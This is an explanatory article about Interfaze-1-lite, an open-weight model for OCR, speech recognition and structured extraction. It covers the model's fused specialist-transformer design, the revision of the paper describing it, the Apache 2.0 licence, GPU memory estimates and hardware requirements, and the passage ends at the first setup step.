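# Interfaze-1-lite, an open-weight model for OCR, speech recognition and structured extraction

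## What Interfaze released and what the model is for

Interfaze-1-lite is an artificial intelligence model that Interfaze, a startup in San Francisco, released on 5 October 2026. Its main functions are optical character recognition (OCR), which turns images of text into text; speech recognition, which turns spoken words into text; and structured extraction, which fills predefined fields, such as an invoice's number and total, with values from a document or recording so that other software can use them.

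The model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its trained parameters and run it on their own hardware. The developer of an open-weight model may still keep its training data and code private. Interfaze released the model under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use, and says it runs on a single graphics processor (GPU) with 80GB of memory. An accounting firm that may not send client files to an outside service could therefore, in principle, process them on one of its own machines.

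Interfaze-1-lite accepts text, images, audio and files such as PDFs. It returns plain text or JSON, a text format of named fields and values that almost any programming language can parse. Its context window, the most it can take into account at once, is 128,000 tokens, and a single response can be up to 32,000 tokens long. Tokens are the pieces of text, often words or parts of words, that a language model reads and writes. Interfaze's larger hosted model, which is easy to confuse with this one, had the same output limit in May 2026 but a context window of a million tokens.

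In practice, users will often reach the output limit before they fill the context window. An English token averages about three quarters of a word, so 32,000 tokens come to roughly 24,000 words, and in JSON some of those tokens go to field names and brackets. The text of a 60,000-word contract fits in the context window, but the model cannot return all of it in one response. A response listing only the parties, the dates and the notice period would be far below the limit.

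### An invoice and a phone call

On 23 November 2026, Interfaze's home page, *A model built for deterministic tasks*, included a sample invoice from Northwind Supply Co. to Acme Robotics for robot parts. OCR turns the image of the invoice into characters: the invoice number INV-20931, the date 2026-06-28, the words "Net 30", the amounts for the four items, the subtotal, the tax and the total. A person reading this text will see "Total" beside $491.18, but an accounting program needs each figure in its own named field.

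Structured extraction supplies those fields. A developer writes a schema that gives each field a name and a type, such as text for `vendor` and a number for `total`, and the model returns a JSON object that follows the schema. In Interfaze's example, the total comes back as the number 491.18, along with the currency, the words on the page that support it, a bounding box that gives those words' coordinates, and a confidence score. The score is the model's estimate, from 0 to 1, of how likely the value is to be right. The payment terms score 0.88, and the company flags them for review. The example looks like a mock-up rather than a real run, because the invoice in the picture is in English but the JSON beside it has a line item in Japanese.

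Some of the values a business wants do not appear on the page. Northwind's invoice gives no due date, only "Net 30", so a person or program has to add 30 days to 28 June to get 28 July. Interfaze gives the example of a passport, where a network trained only to read text can find the date of birth but cannot calculate the holder's age. The company therefore joined small networks of that kind to a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, so that one request can cover both reading and arithmetic.

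Developers already use general-purpose large language models (LLMs) for this job, but errors can go unnoticed. According to Help Net Security's *Cloudflare bets you're overpaying an LLM to read your invoices* (2026), an article about a rival extraction model called Clairic, an LLM may write JSON that software cannot parse, miscopy a digit, or return an excerpt without its location in the source. Teams respond with parsers, schema checks and retries. A schema check will catch broken JSON but pass a misread digit, because 497.18 is as valid a number as 491.18.

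Cloudflare, the internet company that developed Clairic, published an example showing that valid output can be wrong. It asked the model for a tracking number that a customer's email did not contain. Clairic correctly returned an empty value, but also returned a fallback guess of $52.10, which was the sales tax. Help Net Security points out that a program reading the guess field would have stored the tax as a tracking number.

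That example is relevant to Interfaze's advertising, which promises "Type safe output, zero hallucinations". Software can enforce type safety, which concerns the output's format, but a hallucination is an invented value, and ruling one out requires comparing the value with the document.

Suppose Acme's bookkeeper phones Northwind to dispute the bill, and Northwind records the call. Speech recognition turns the audio into words. Diarization identifies who said each part, so that an offer to waive the tax is attributed to Northwind, not Acme. Interfaze's hosted service returns a transcript in short chunks, each with a speaker label. According to Interfaze's April product update, *We got into YC P26, faster responses, OCR improvements and more* (2026), this format replaced a separate list of speakers and roughly halved the output tokens for transcription.

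Structured extraction can then process the transcript the same way it processed the invoice, using a schema with fields for the invoice number, the disputed amount and the date of the promised callback. Errors carry over from one step to the next. If speech recognition turns "fifteen dollars" into "fifty dollars", the disputed amount will be wrong even though it is a well-formed number in the correct field.

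### Two meanings of "deterministic"

Interfaze calls this kind of work "deterministic", including in the title of its launch post, *The First Open Weight Model for Deterministic Work: Interfaze 1 Lite*. The company means, roughly, tasks with one right answer. For example, the total on the Northwind invoice can only be $491.18, whereas a polite reply to Northwind could be written in many acceptable ways. In March 2026 the company, until then called JigsawStack, described deterministic tasks as those where developers expect high accuracy, structured output and reliable automated processing. In *Interfaze*, their profile on the website of the startup investor Y Combinator, the founders contrast this with work that has a person in the loop, which they say suits LLMs and is "highly non-deterministic in nature".

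Interfaze argued the case at more length in May. A person asked to read a 50-page PDF, map every word to its position in another document and translate it all into Chinese would be slow and expensive and make many mistakes. People are good at nuance and decisions but bad at clerical work on that scale, and the company thinks transformers are similar in both respects. Small networks trained for a single task, by contrast, are accurate at that task and return coordinates and confidence scores, but are useless for anything else. The company says they are "up to 100x more accurate" but gives no measurement to support the figure, though its general argument doesn't depend on it.

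The company applies the label "deterministic" more loosely than its own explanation allows. Its list of deterministic tasks includes web search and translation, although a competent translator can render most sentences in several ways. Even an invoice field may have no single right answer until somebody writes the rule. Northwind's payment terms could go into a database as "Net 30", "30 days" or the number 30. A more useful test for a prospective user is whether two careful people with the same instructions would write down the same value. If they would, the user can count the model's errors; otherwise, the instructions need work before the choice of model matters much.

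Programmers use "deterministic" in another sense, to describe a program that always gives the same output for the same input, whether or not the output is right. A program that reads the Northwind total as 497.18 on every run is deterministic in this sense. A model is not deterministic if it writes the terms as "Net 30" on one run and "30 days" on the next, even if it always gets the total right. This variation can cause trouble, for example in software that looks for duplicate invoices by exact match.

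Language models often give different outputs for the same input. They generate one token at a time, choosing each from candidates with different probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Even at temperature zero, when the model always picks the most likely candidate, the same input will eventually produce a different output, as the Substack writer zansara explains. One word changes, and the rest of the answer diverges from there. This happens because computers round their results, and the rounding depends on the order in which a GPU adds numbers, which can vary with how many requests it is handling. When two candidates are almost tied, a tiny rounding difference is enough to change which one is picked.

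Interfaze promises repeatable output for one mode of its hosted model. This mode, called partial activation, runs a single specialist network, such as the one for OCR, without the transformer that normally generates the answer. Interfaze said in May that the mode's output is "deterministic and consistent on every run". The mode has a fixed output format and handles one task per request, so it can't fill the Northwind schema or produce values that need a calculation, such as the due date. Interfaze made this promise almost five months before it released interfaze-1-lite.

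Interfaze has published no equivalent commitment for the full model, in which the transformer writes the JSON. Its November home page claims first place "on consistency and vision benchmarks", but the nine benchmarks in the table on that page measure whether answers are right, not how often repeated runs agree. Where the company goes into detail, it uses "consistent" to mean that responses have the same fields, with the same types. Anyone who needs identical values from one run to the next can test for this by running a sample of files through the model several times, on the hardware and settings they intend to use.

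### From JigsawStack to Interfaze-1.1-Lite

The company's founders are Yoeven Khemlani and Harsha Khurdula. Khemlani, the chief executive, has a background in computer vision on small devices. Khurdula, the chief technology officer, has worked on computer vision and on reinforcement learning for small language models. Their earlier product, JigsawStack, offered a separate small model for each task. JigsawStack later listed the problems that customers and the company had found with this approach. Extracting and translating a document's text took calls to two models, which the customer had to connect. The custom interfaces were hard to fit into standard developer tools. Each model also needed its own training pipeline and research. Interfaze, the replacement, is a single system that takes a written prompt and returns output in whatever structure the developer defines.

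Interfaze's blog dates the first version, Interfaze-Beta, to 7 October 2025. Its design had little in common with the present one. According to Interfaze's launch description, a router predicted the type and difficulty of each request, then sent it to one of several small models, most of them JigsawStack's. If the small model's confidence seemed low, a stronger general-purpose model took over. The company aimed this version at "developer tasks" in general, including coding, and advertised its score on a mathematics competition, and only later narrowed its pitch to deterministic work.

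On 26 March 2026 the company announced that it would trade under the name Interfaze. JigsawStack remains the legal entity, and existing agreements and licences did not change, so contracts may still carry the old name. In April Interfaze announced that it had joined Y Combinator's spring 2026 batch. Y Combinator lists the company as founded in 2025, with a team of five. That is a very small supplier to depend on for invoice processing, which is a practical argument for open weights, because a downloaded copy will keep working whatever happens to the business.

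The hosted model with the combined design followed on 11 May 2026, at $1.50 per million input tokens and $3.50 per million output tokens. In July, the sample code on an earlier version of Interfaze's home page, *A model built for deterministic tasks*, still used the name "interfaze-beta", which had belonged to the router system from the previous autumn. By November the company was calling its hosted model Interfaze-1. All nine benchmark scores it published in July reappear unchanged under the new name, which suggests that the company renamed the model without changing it.

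Interfaze released Interfaze-1-lite, its first downloadable general model, on 5 October. By 23 November it was offering a successor, Interfaze-1.1-Lite, as its open-weight model, with a launch post titled *Interfaze 1.1 Lite: The Truly Open Weight Model for Deterministic Work*. It was recommending the hosted Interfaze-1 to customers who want the highest accuracy. The benchmark table on the company's home page now includes Interfaze-1 and Interfaze-1.1-Lite but not Interfaze-1-lite, so its "Lite" figures are for the newer model.

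## How the model combines specialist networks with a transformer

Interfaze's founders and a colleague, Vineet Agarwal, described the design in a research paper, which they posted in February 2026 and later rewrote around a different architecture. Both versions evaluate a model named Interfaze-Beta and neither tests interfaze-1-lite, so the paper is good evidence of the company's approach but only indirect evidence about the downloadable model.

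The revised version of Interfaze starts from the same contrast as the May version, between accurate but narrow specialist networks and flexible but error-prone transformers. The specialists, such as the convolutional networks (CNNs) that detect local patterns in an image, give confidence scores that reflect how legible the text was. But they fail on formats missing from their training data, and retraining them is expensive. Transformers can handle unfamiliar layouts, but they place bounding boxes imprecisely and fabricate values when a scan is poor.

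A transformer's confidence also means something different, because it is the probability of the next token, which depends on what would make sense there as well as on what is visible. If a coffee stain covered the total on the Northwind invoice, a transformer could add the subtotal and the tax and output $491.18 with very high confidence, without having read any of its digits. An auditor would want to know that the total was a guess, even if it was a good one.

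### The case against calling specialists as tools

Developers often combine specialist networks with a large model by letting the model call them as tools. The large model sends the page to an OCR program and writes the answer from the text it gets back. Interfaze objects that the large model still writes the final output, so it can paraphrase or drop a detail while formatting. It can't detect when the OCR program has misread a character or skipped a line. It receives bounding boxes as digits in text and may copy them wrongly. Each pass adds delay, and the model's choice of tool is unpredictable. Interfaze accepts tool calling for coordinating the steps of a larger job, but rejects it where a specialist's output has to reach the user unchanged and the two models need to check each other.

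Some of these problems have simpler solutions than a new architecture. Many large models accept images, so a developer can send the page with the OCR text and ask the model to compare them. A few lines of code can save the OCR program's coordinates and attach them to the response, so the large model never has to copy them.

The first objection also applies to the fused model, because its transformer writes the answer token by token. In an example from Interfaze's launch post of May 2026, *A new model architecture built for high accuracy at scale*, a developer asks for the text of a magazine page and the pixel coordinates of its three drawings. The model returns the twelve coordinates inside the JSON that the transformer writes, which is the kind of text channel the paper criticizes. The raw results printed beside the answer cover only the OCR, so a developer who doubts the box around a drawing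 can check it only against the page.

The company also recommends tool calling at a higher level, with Interfaze itself as the tool. Answering questions on the forum Hacker News in May, Khemlani described agents in which a general-purpose model handles the conversation with the user and delegates jobs such as OCR to Interfaze. The general-purpose model can paraphrase Interfaze's output, as it can any other tool's.

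### One request, from image to JSON

When a developer sends the Northwind invoice with a schema, the first stage, which Interfaze calls ingress, converts the file to a standard form, identifies the type of data and what the user wants, and runs quick safety checks. It also checks a cache for work it has already done. This can make the hosted service look repeatable in tests, because repeated requests can return the same stored result. One Hacker News user ran the same image two or three times and thought the output "seemed deterministic", which the cache alone could explain.

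Ingress then switches on the task adapters that the request needs. An adapter is a small set of added weights that fits a larger network to one task without retraining the whole network. Interfaze-Beta has adapters for OCR and page layout, finding objects in pictures, finding buttons and menus in screenshots, speech recognition with diarization, translation, and simple classification. The invoice needs the adapter for OCR and page layout.

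The next step is the centre of the design. A transformer works on vectors, which are lists of numbers, and it converts every token it reads into a vector of a fixed length *d*. The space of all such vectors is its embedding space. During training, tokens with related uses tend to end up near each other in it. A specialist network also produces vectors, but of its own length and with its own meaning, so the transformer can't use them directly. Each adapter therefore ends in a projection, a trained conversion into the transformer's embedding space. In its simplest form a projection is

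*e* = *Wh* + *b*

where *h* is the specialist's vector, *e* is the converted one, and training sets the matrix *W* and the vector *b*. If a specialist described a patch of the page with 512 numbers and the transformer used 4,096, *W* would have 4,096 rows and 512 columns. (These sizes are only an illustration.)

The OCR specialist gives the transformer a short sequence of vectors, whereas an OCR tool would give it the string "Total $491.18". The string records only the final choice of characters, but the vectors could in principle also encode that the third digit looked mostly like a 1 and slightly like a 7. The transformer could then use the subtotal and tax, which are also in its input, to determine the correct digit.

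This transformer, which the paper calls the decoder, processes the converted vectors and the prompt tokens in one sequence, an arrangement known as early fusion. Its attention mechanism can then relate a patch of the page to a word in the schema. The model gets web pages, search results and code output separately, by issuing calls to a browser, a web index, a code execution environment and a data store. Interfaze says it trained the model to use these services, and so describes them as built in.

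Before the decoder answers, the system merges its evidence by removing duplicate detections and giving less weight to low-confidence signals. An extra reasoning stage for hard problems is off by default. If part of the process fails or times out, a fallback tries another path. The decoder then writes its answer, another stage maps it onto the developer's schema, and a validation layer enforces the types and structure. The authors say that tying each field to the merged evidence makes the values accurate as well as valid, but about one value in five is still wrong on the company's own test of structured output.

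The response also includes the specialists' raw results, which the company calls precontext. These are a list of records, each with a task name and a result in a fixed format. An OCR result contains lines and words with their bounding boxes and confidence scores, a speech result contains timestamps and speaker labels, and a web search result contains the pages found.

In the precontext for the magazine example, the first line of text runs straight across the columns in a single box 1,323 pixels wide, so "observant" comes before "He was so" instead of after it. The line's average confidence is 0.99. The final answer has the words in the right order. Precontext is therefore useful for checking characters and positions but can be misleading about reading order, and a high confidence score doesn't mean that a line makes sense. A Hacker News user noticed the same box and asked whether the model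 could detect columns. Khemlani suggested asking the model to detect each column as an object, since plain text extraction works at the level of words and sentences.

### Mixture of architectures and mixture of experts

Interfaze now calls the design a "Mixture-of-Architecture", a name that is easy to confuse with mixture of experts, a common design for large language models. In a mixture of experts, some transformer layers contain many similar blocks, called experts, and a small gate chooses a few of them for each token. This saves computation. Zyphra's *ZAYA1-8B*, for example, uses only 760 million of its 8.4 billion parameters at a time, or about 9%. The gate learns which experts to use during training, so engineers don't have to assign them to tasks such as reading invoices or recognizing speech.

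Interfaze's specialists are different kinds of network, and people chose their jobs in advance. One takes in pixels and another sound, and the system selects them for a whole request instead of token by token. An OCR network can produce a readable result without the transformer, whereas an expert taken out of a mixture-of-experts language model would be useless because its input and output are intermediate numbers from neighbouring layers.

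### Running one specialist alone

Partial activation, the mode that skips the decoder, takes advantage of this. A developer selects it by naming one task in the system prompt, the standing instructions sent with a request. The tasks include OCR, object detection, speech recognition, translation and web search. In the launch post, Interfaze transcribes a podcast of an hour and 35 minutes this way in about 50 seconds. The result is weaker in the post's OCR example, a handwritten poem. The first line has an average confidence of 0.78, and the second comes out as "Welcome and faint wei my heart was beating", with no decoder to correct the wording.

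Interfaze claims in the paper that partial activation gives the same results as the precontext from a full request, because both use the same specialists. One user compared the full model with OCR alone on a photograph of a typewritten page from a bound book, distorted near the spine and full of typed corrections. The full model made a few minor errors, did better than any of the several language models the user had tried, and cost about 25 cents. OCR alone cost about 8 cents but left out whole lines and made many mistakes. Another commenter suspected promotion because the user's account was new, though the report also criticized the OCR-only results. Khemlani accepted the report, saying that the OCR-only mode runs a much smaller part of the model and that the company still had to work out how much of the model OCR needs.

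If the specialist's output was the same both times, the missing lines in the full model's output must have come from somewhere else. A decoder can guess a blurred word from the words around it, but not an entire line. Perhaps the projected vectors held information that the specialist's text output had lost, which would support fusion. Or perhaps the full model processed the page image through a separate component. The paper's OCR section includes an optional vision-language model, a transformer that reads images directly, and Khemlani has said that Interfaze's transformer has its own general vision and audio encoders. One page isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, but a developer who plans to save money with partial activation should test it on the worst scans first.

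### The paper before and after its revision

Interfaze has described three designs in about a year. The October 2025 router system, described in *intefaze beta v1*, used a stronger general-purpose model only when a small one seemed likely to fail. In the February paper's design, a controller ran separate tools, condensed their results and always passed them to whichever general-purpose language model the system was configured to use. The revision replaces this design with one fused model.

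| | February 2026 version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| What the language model receives from a specialist | Text and structured data in a compact prompt | Vectors in the decoder's embedding space |
| What writes the answer | A separate general-purpose language model | The decoder of the fused model |
| How the system decides what to run | A controller picks tools, and uses more of them on difficult requests | Ingress switches on adapters |
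| Experiments with parts removed | Document and chart parsers, context preparation, the reasoning stage | None with fusion removed |
| Main weaknesses the authors name | Delay and unnecessary tool use | Tasks without a specialist, the cost of retraining, confident errors that spread |

In its revision, Interfaze criticises systems that route requests between models and says "We avoid routing entirely". It makes this argument in the introduction and the survey of earlier work, neither of which mentions that the previous design had a router. Both designs are called Interfaze-Beta, so a score quoted under that name could belong to either.

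The system no longer chooses which language model will answer a request, but it still does routing in a broader sense, because ingress must identify the task and activate the right specialists. A photograph of a shop counter with a price list in the background might need object detection, OCR or both. If ingress activates only object detection, the decoder won't get the OCR specialist's reading of the prices.

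At the May launch, the company was already describing a merged architecture, but a Hacker News user quoted the paper's February wording about separate perception modules and concluded that the system was "very harness-shaped", meaning that it resembled software wrapped around a language model. Another user asked whether a small network was making routing decisions for a transformer. Khemlani replied that it was "the other way round" and that Interfaze had adapted its specialists to share the transformer's vector space. In OCR, for example, he said that a CNN makes the first pass, the system converts the result into tokens the transformer can read, and the transformer corrects it where necessary. His description matches the revised paper.

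### Does fusion make the model more accurate?

Interfaze attributes its accuracy to the fused specialists. It made a similar argument in May, when it credited its OCR results partly to object detection and translation working in the same vector space. A direct test would keep the specialists and the decoder the same and change only the connection between them. In one run the decoder would receive the specialists' vectors, and in another their results as ordinary text. A third run, in which the decoder had only its own image input, would show how much the specialists add.

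The revised paper has no such experiment. It compares Interfaze-Beta with SAM 3, Meta's model for outlining objects in images, but the two systems differ in much more than fusion.

In the February version's tests, removing the parsers for text, diagrams and charts lowered scores on two sets of questions about diagrams and charts by 4 to 7 points. Turning off the step that condensed the tools' results lowered the score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, by about 2 points. The February version attributed most of the improvement to the small models and tools and to the way the system prepared their results. These results are decent evidence that specialists help a language model, but they support using the specialists as tools, as that system did, which the revision argues against.

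In the revised description of speech recognition, the decoder reads a transcript, which weakens the case further. If the specialist mistook "fifteen dollars" for "fifty dollars" in the phone call about the Northwind bill, it would pass on "fifty". The decoder might detect that "fifty" doesn't fit the conversation, but it couldn't check the audio. A large model that called a transcription tool would have the same limitation.

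The paper's overview of the specialists describes their combined output as JSON, containing utterances, lines of text and boxes, which enters the decoder through the shared embedding space. Every language model converts its prompt into embedding vectors, so this would be hard to distinguish from pasting the JSON into a prompt. Elsewhere the paper says that a specialist sends vectors and never a string. The two descriptions could apply to different specialists, and the OCR network may well be more deeply fused than the speech network. The paper would be more convincing if it specified which description applies to each specialist.

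The benchmarks also don't show how much the specialist networks contribute. Four of the nine in the revised paper involve no image or sound. They test database queries, science questions, multilingual questions and structured output, and the structured output benchmark gives the model images and recordings already converted to text. GPQA Diamond is the only benchmark in both versions of the paper, and Interfaze-Beta's score on it rose from 81.3% to 92.4%. Its questions are pure text, so fused vision and hearing are unlikely to explain the increase.

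The model may be as accurate as the company says, but nobody outside the company can tell how much of that accuracy comes from fusion. There is no published evidence that fusion alone would beat a working combination of OCR and a language model. A team that already has such a combination would learn more by running both systems on a few hundred of its own documents.

### Limits of the design, and the open-weight model

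The main weaknesses Interfaze acknowledges in the revision are that the fused design helps only with tasks for which a specialist exists, and that adding or updating a specialist takes further training. In May a Hacker News user asked about fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on one's own data. Khemlani said it wasn't on the company's roadmap and that Interfaze would rather train unusual cases into the general model. A customer with an unusual document type would then have to wait for the company to add it.

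The paper also warns that a specialist can be confidently wrong and that its error can spread to the answer. Merging offers little protection because it reduces the weight of doubtful signals but not confident ones. Checking the arithmetic might still reveal a misread total. But if the specialist reads invoice number INV-20931 as INV-20981 with a confidence of 0.99, nothing else on the page contradicts it, and the precontext will show the same wrong digit with the same high score. Catching that error requires a source outside the document, such as a list of open invoices.

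The February version of the paper lists delay first among the system's limitations, and the revision presents a single pass through one model as the solution. In May, one user of the hosted service waited 20 to 25 seconds to extract five fields from an image and called that unusable at scale. Khemlani promised more GPUs and further optimisation.

Of the components described in the paper, model weights can contain only the specialists, adapters, projections and decoder. The cache, safety checks, schema validation and code that assembles precontext are part of the surrounding software, which a developer may release or keep private. The web index, browser sessions and data store are live services that Interfaze operates, so an offline copy of interfaze-1-lite can't use them.

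Interfaze's November home page offers both Interfaze-1 and Interfaze-1.1-Lite but has only one description of the architecture, so it is unclear whether the two are built alike. A model card that lists OCR and speech recognition would confirm that interfaze-1-lite can do both, but not that it uses the design in the paper, since an ordinary transformer with image and audio encoders can do them too. Separate specialist weights, with projections into the decoder, would be much better evidence of that design.

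## Getting the weights and running them on one GPU

The interfaze-1-lite repository is on Hugging Face, where users can read its licence, configuration and file list in a browser before downloading the weights. The weights may take up tens of gigabytes, and renting a GPU that can hold them costs money by the hour.

### Licence, base model and training data

The Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone run the model for any purpose, modify it, redistribute it and build it into a paid product, all free of charge. Its conditions apply mainly to people who redistribute the model, so an accounting firm that runs it only on its own machines has almost nothing to do. Anyone who redistributes it must include a copy of the licence, keep the existing copyright and attribution notices, mark the files they changed, and reproduce the attributions in the repository's NOTICE file, if there is one.

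The licence also covers any patents that contributors hold on their own contributions, though a user who sues over patents in the model loses that protection. It gives no right to use Interfaze's trademarks and no warranty, so a firm that uses the model bears any losses from its errors. Customers who want a provider to be accountable for the service need a contract. Interfaze offers large customers service-level agreements and a self-hosted deployment, according to its *Pricing* page.

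If the decoder began as another company's model, that company's terms still apply to it, whatever licence Interfaze chooses. A base model under Apache 2.0 would add little more than another notice. Meta's Llama licences require products to display "Built with Llama", and companies with more than 700 million monthly users need Meta's permission. Interfaze's paper doesn't name a base model for the decoder, but the company does seem to build on other people's models at times. Its July home page links to an update about "Diffusion Gemma ASR", and Gemma is Google's family of open-weight models.

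To see whether interfaze-1-lite was built on another model, readers can check the `base_model` entry at the top of the model card, the licence and notice files, and the `architectures` line in `config.json`. The `architectures` line shows whose code the model uses, but it is weaker evidence of where the weights came from, because a developer can train a new model from scratch using someone else's architecture.

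Apache 2.0 doesn't require Interfaze to publish its training data or training code. Interfaze trained Interfaze-Beta's specialist networks in-house on a mixture of public and proprietary data, but the paper doesn't explain how the company selected that data. Withholding this information is normal for open-weight models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. However, Mozilla also describes a Swiss public consortium that published its model's weights, data and training code.

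The GitHub repository should show whether Interfaze released training code for the lite model or only inference code, which loads the model and processes a file. Training code would include the procedure for updating the weights and, ideally, links to datasets. The licence allows a firm with unusual documents, such as its own delivery notes, to fine-tune the model on them, but without Interfaze's training code the firm would have to work out how to update a specialist, its projection and the decoder together.

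### What to look for in the files

Interfaze's home page and paper give no parameter count, number format or file size for interfaze-1-lite. A standard Hugging Face repository contains all three, and the numbers needed for the memory calculation below.

| Question | Where to look |
|---|---|
| How large are the weights? | `total_size`, in bytes, in the index file that accompanies the weight files |
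| What number format do they use? | `dtype` or `torch_dtype`, and `quantization_config`, in `config.json` |
| How much memory will each token take? | `num_hidden_layers`, `num_key_value_heads` and `head_dim` in `config.json` |
| Can the model take in images or sound directly? | `vision_config` and `audio_config` in `config.json` |
| Does it need its own program code? | `auto_map` in `config.json`, and any Python files |

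vLLM's *Qwen3.8 2.4T A95B* page applies the same method to a much larger model. (vLLM is a widely used open-source program for serving language models.) The page identifies that model as text-only partly because its `config.json` has no `vision_config`. In an Interfaze download, the specialists would probably show up as separate files, for example for a text detector or a speaker network.

A complete set of specialists would include many networks. Speech recognition in Interfaze-Beta uses five, according to Interfaze. One detects speech in the recording, one identifies the language, and one transcribes the words. Another marks the segments where somebody is talking, and the last turns each segment into a vector so the system can group segments by voice. A download without the last network could still transcribe Northwind's phone call but might not be able to tell the bookkeeper from the supplier.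 OCR uses one network to find lines of text and another to read them, with three optional models to support them: a second reader, a small language model that adjusts box coordinates, and a vision-language model that fills in fields. The architecture diagram on Interfaze's November home page lists five specialists and "+10 more" but doesn't show which of the company's models contain them.

Interfaze-Beta uses ordinary program code to turn PDF pages into images, put the lines of text in reading order, and match speaker labels to the transcript by comparing times. If the Interfaze-1-lite repository contains only weights, users will have to write or find this code themselves.

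### What stays on Interfaze's servers

The hosted model runs code in a sandbox, which, like the web index, browser and data store, can't be part of the weights. Interfaze's *The AI model built for deterministic developer tasks*, the company's Hugging Face profile from before the release, advertises built-in code execution, so someone who finds the lite model through that profile could easily assume that the sandbox comes with it. At most, the local model has learned to write a request to run code, which the user's own software must then carry out. A locked-down container with Python can replace the sandbox fairly easily, but a web index is harder to replace.

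The sample code poses a more serious risk to confidential files. The examples on Interfaze's home page create a client with Interfaze's own SDK and an API key, without specifying a server address. This code sends documents to the hosted service. A developer who downloads the weights and then copies an example could upload confidential files while believing they are being processed locally. Using an OpenAI-compatible client with its server address set to the local machine avoids this.

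A user can check whether the downloaded package contacts outside servers by loading the model, cutting off the network and processing a file. In Docker, which runs programs in isolated containers, the option `--network none` cuts off the network. If OCR, transcription and extraction all still work, they don't depend on Interfaze's servers. Searching the repository's Python files for the address of Interfaze's API may also reveal calls that run only in unusual cases. vLLM sends anonymous usage statistics to its developers by default, and setting `VLLM_NO_USAGE_STATS=1` turns that off.

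### The successor, Interfaze-1.1-Lite

Interfaze calls the new model "Truly Open Weight" in the title of its launch post, but its home page doesn't explain "truly" or list the changes from interfaze-1-lite. The title alone isn't evidence of a new licence, extra files or a problem with the first release.

Someone starting now should compare the two repositories. Different licence files would show a change in terms, different file lists would show added or missing specialists, and different `config.json` files would show a change in size, format or architecture. A team already running interfaze-1-lite need not hurry to switch. It should keep its copy and first run the same test files through both models.

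### How much memory the model needs

Two things take up most of the GPU's memory: the weights and the attention cache. The weights need

memory for weights = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

The weights of a model with 30 billion parameters take 60GB at 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter, or 30GB at 8 bits (one byte). Compression can shrink them further. In GitLab's *Example model deployment with vLLM*, the weights of GPT OSS 120B, an open-weight OpenAI model with about 120 billion parameters, take 61GB, or roughly half a byte per parameter.

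The attention cache grows with the length of the text. For each token, every attention layer computes two vectors, a key and a value, which later tokens use to look back at it. Keeping these vectors in memory saves the model from recomputing them for every new token it writes. The cache needs

memory for cache = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number × tokens

The 2 stands for the key and the value. Key-value heads are the separate sets of keys and values within a layer, and the head size is the length of each vector. As an illustration, take a model with 48 layers, 8 key-value heads, a head size of 128 and two bytes per number. These are plausible values for a mid-sized model, not Interfaze's own configuration. Each token then takes

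2 × 48 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 196,608 bytes

or about 0.2MB. A request that fills the 128,000-token context window takes about 25GB. An invoice with 2,000 input and 500 output tokens takes about 0.5GB, so ten such invoices at once need only 5GB.

In GitLab's example of running GPT OSS 120B on an 80GB card, about 76GB is usable. The weights take 61GB and the serving software 2GB, which leaves 13GB for the cache. The model needs only about 36KB of cache per token, so 13GB holds some 370,000 tokens, enough for around ten requests of 32,000 tokens each.

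The same budget gives a rough upper limit on the size of interfaze-1-lite. If 76GB must hold 2GB of overhead and one full-length request at the illustrative 25GB, 49GB remains for weights. That is enough for about 49 billion parameters at 8 bits or 24 billion at 16 bits, less whatever the specialists and image processing need. The real model may be much smaller. A company could also say a model runs on one GPU even if it can't handle the longest possible request there. Interfaze says Interfaze-Beta runs on a single GPU too, although the same paper describes its specialists as running on "GPU pools".

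The cache formula can overestimate the memory needed, because some recent models use full attention in only a fraction of their layers. In the large Qwen3.8 model, as vLLM describes it, 23 of the 92 layers use full attention, and the other 69 keep a state that stays the same size however long the text gets. Counting all 92 would make the estimate four times too high. If the example 48-layer model had the same proportions, its cache for 128,000 tokens would shrink from 25GB to about 6GB, plus a small fixed amount. `config.json` normally includes this information too, in entries such as `full_attention_interval` or `layer_types`.

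### Why an A100 may not be enough

Interfaze requires a GPU with compute capability 8.9 or higher. Compute capability is Nvidia's version number for a GPU's built-in functions. It doesn't measure memory or overall speed, so a suitable card also needs enough of both.

| GPU | Memory | Compute capability | Meets the stated requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 80GB | 8.0 | No, the version is too old |
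| RTX 4090 | 24GB | 8.9 | No, too little memory |
| L40S | 48GB | 8.9 | No, too little memory |
| H100 | 80GB | 9.0 | Yes |
| H200 | 141GB | 9.0 | Yes |

vLLM itself needs only version 7.0, according to its *GPU* page. The most likely reason for the higher requirement is FP8, a number format that stores each value in 8 bits. Nvidia added FP8 arithmetic to its hardware with version 8.9. Older cards can store FP8 weights but have to convert them to a larger format before multiplying. The `quantization_config` entry should show whether interfaze-1-lite's weights are in FP8. Another possible reason is that Interfaze may not have tested older cards.

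If the format is FP8, whether the model runs on an A100 depends on the software. In *Does this model only work on CUDA devices with compute capability*, Hugging Face user jcfasi described an error from trying to deploy a different FP8 model through Amazon's cloud. According to the error message, the multiplication function works only on compute capability 8.9, or 9.0 and above. A member of the team that published the model replied that vLLM also supports FP8 on 8.0. The error came from one package, so a newer version of vLLM might have solved it.

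FriendliAI's *Qwen3.8 27B Opus Distill v2 FP8* page reports that Hugging Face's Transformers library instead converts the weights to 16 bits automatically on an A100, and that the model's output stayed coherent. The conversion doubles the memory the weights need, so a 27-billion-parameter model grows from about 27GB to 54GB and still fits, but one with 45 billion would grow to 90GB and fail to load. Other software converts the weights piece by piece during each calculation, so they stay small in memory. On older GPUs, FP8 then saves memory but doesn't increase speed, according to *minimax h3 fp8*, a Hugging Face page for a video model.

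That page also shows how to run a model on a GPU with too little memory to hold it. The software keeps most of the weights in the computer's main memory and moves them to the GPU in groups as it needs them. The video model used about 18GB of GPU memory at its peak, with some 66GB of weights in main memory. The same method might let interfaze-1-lite run on an L40S if its software supports it, but moving weights back and forth is slow, so it suits a trial on fifty documents better than a daily queue of thousands.

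An organization that owns an A100 should therefore try it before renting an H100. That configuration is unsupported, so the organization should check that its results match those from a supported card.

### Setting it up

The steps below are a rough guide to setup if the model works with vLLM. The model card's instructions take precedence over them, particularly if Interfaze supplies a modified server.

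1. Prepare a Linux machine with Python 3.10 to 3.13, the range vLLM supports. Windows users need the Windows Subsystem for Linux or a community version.
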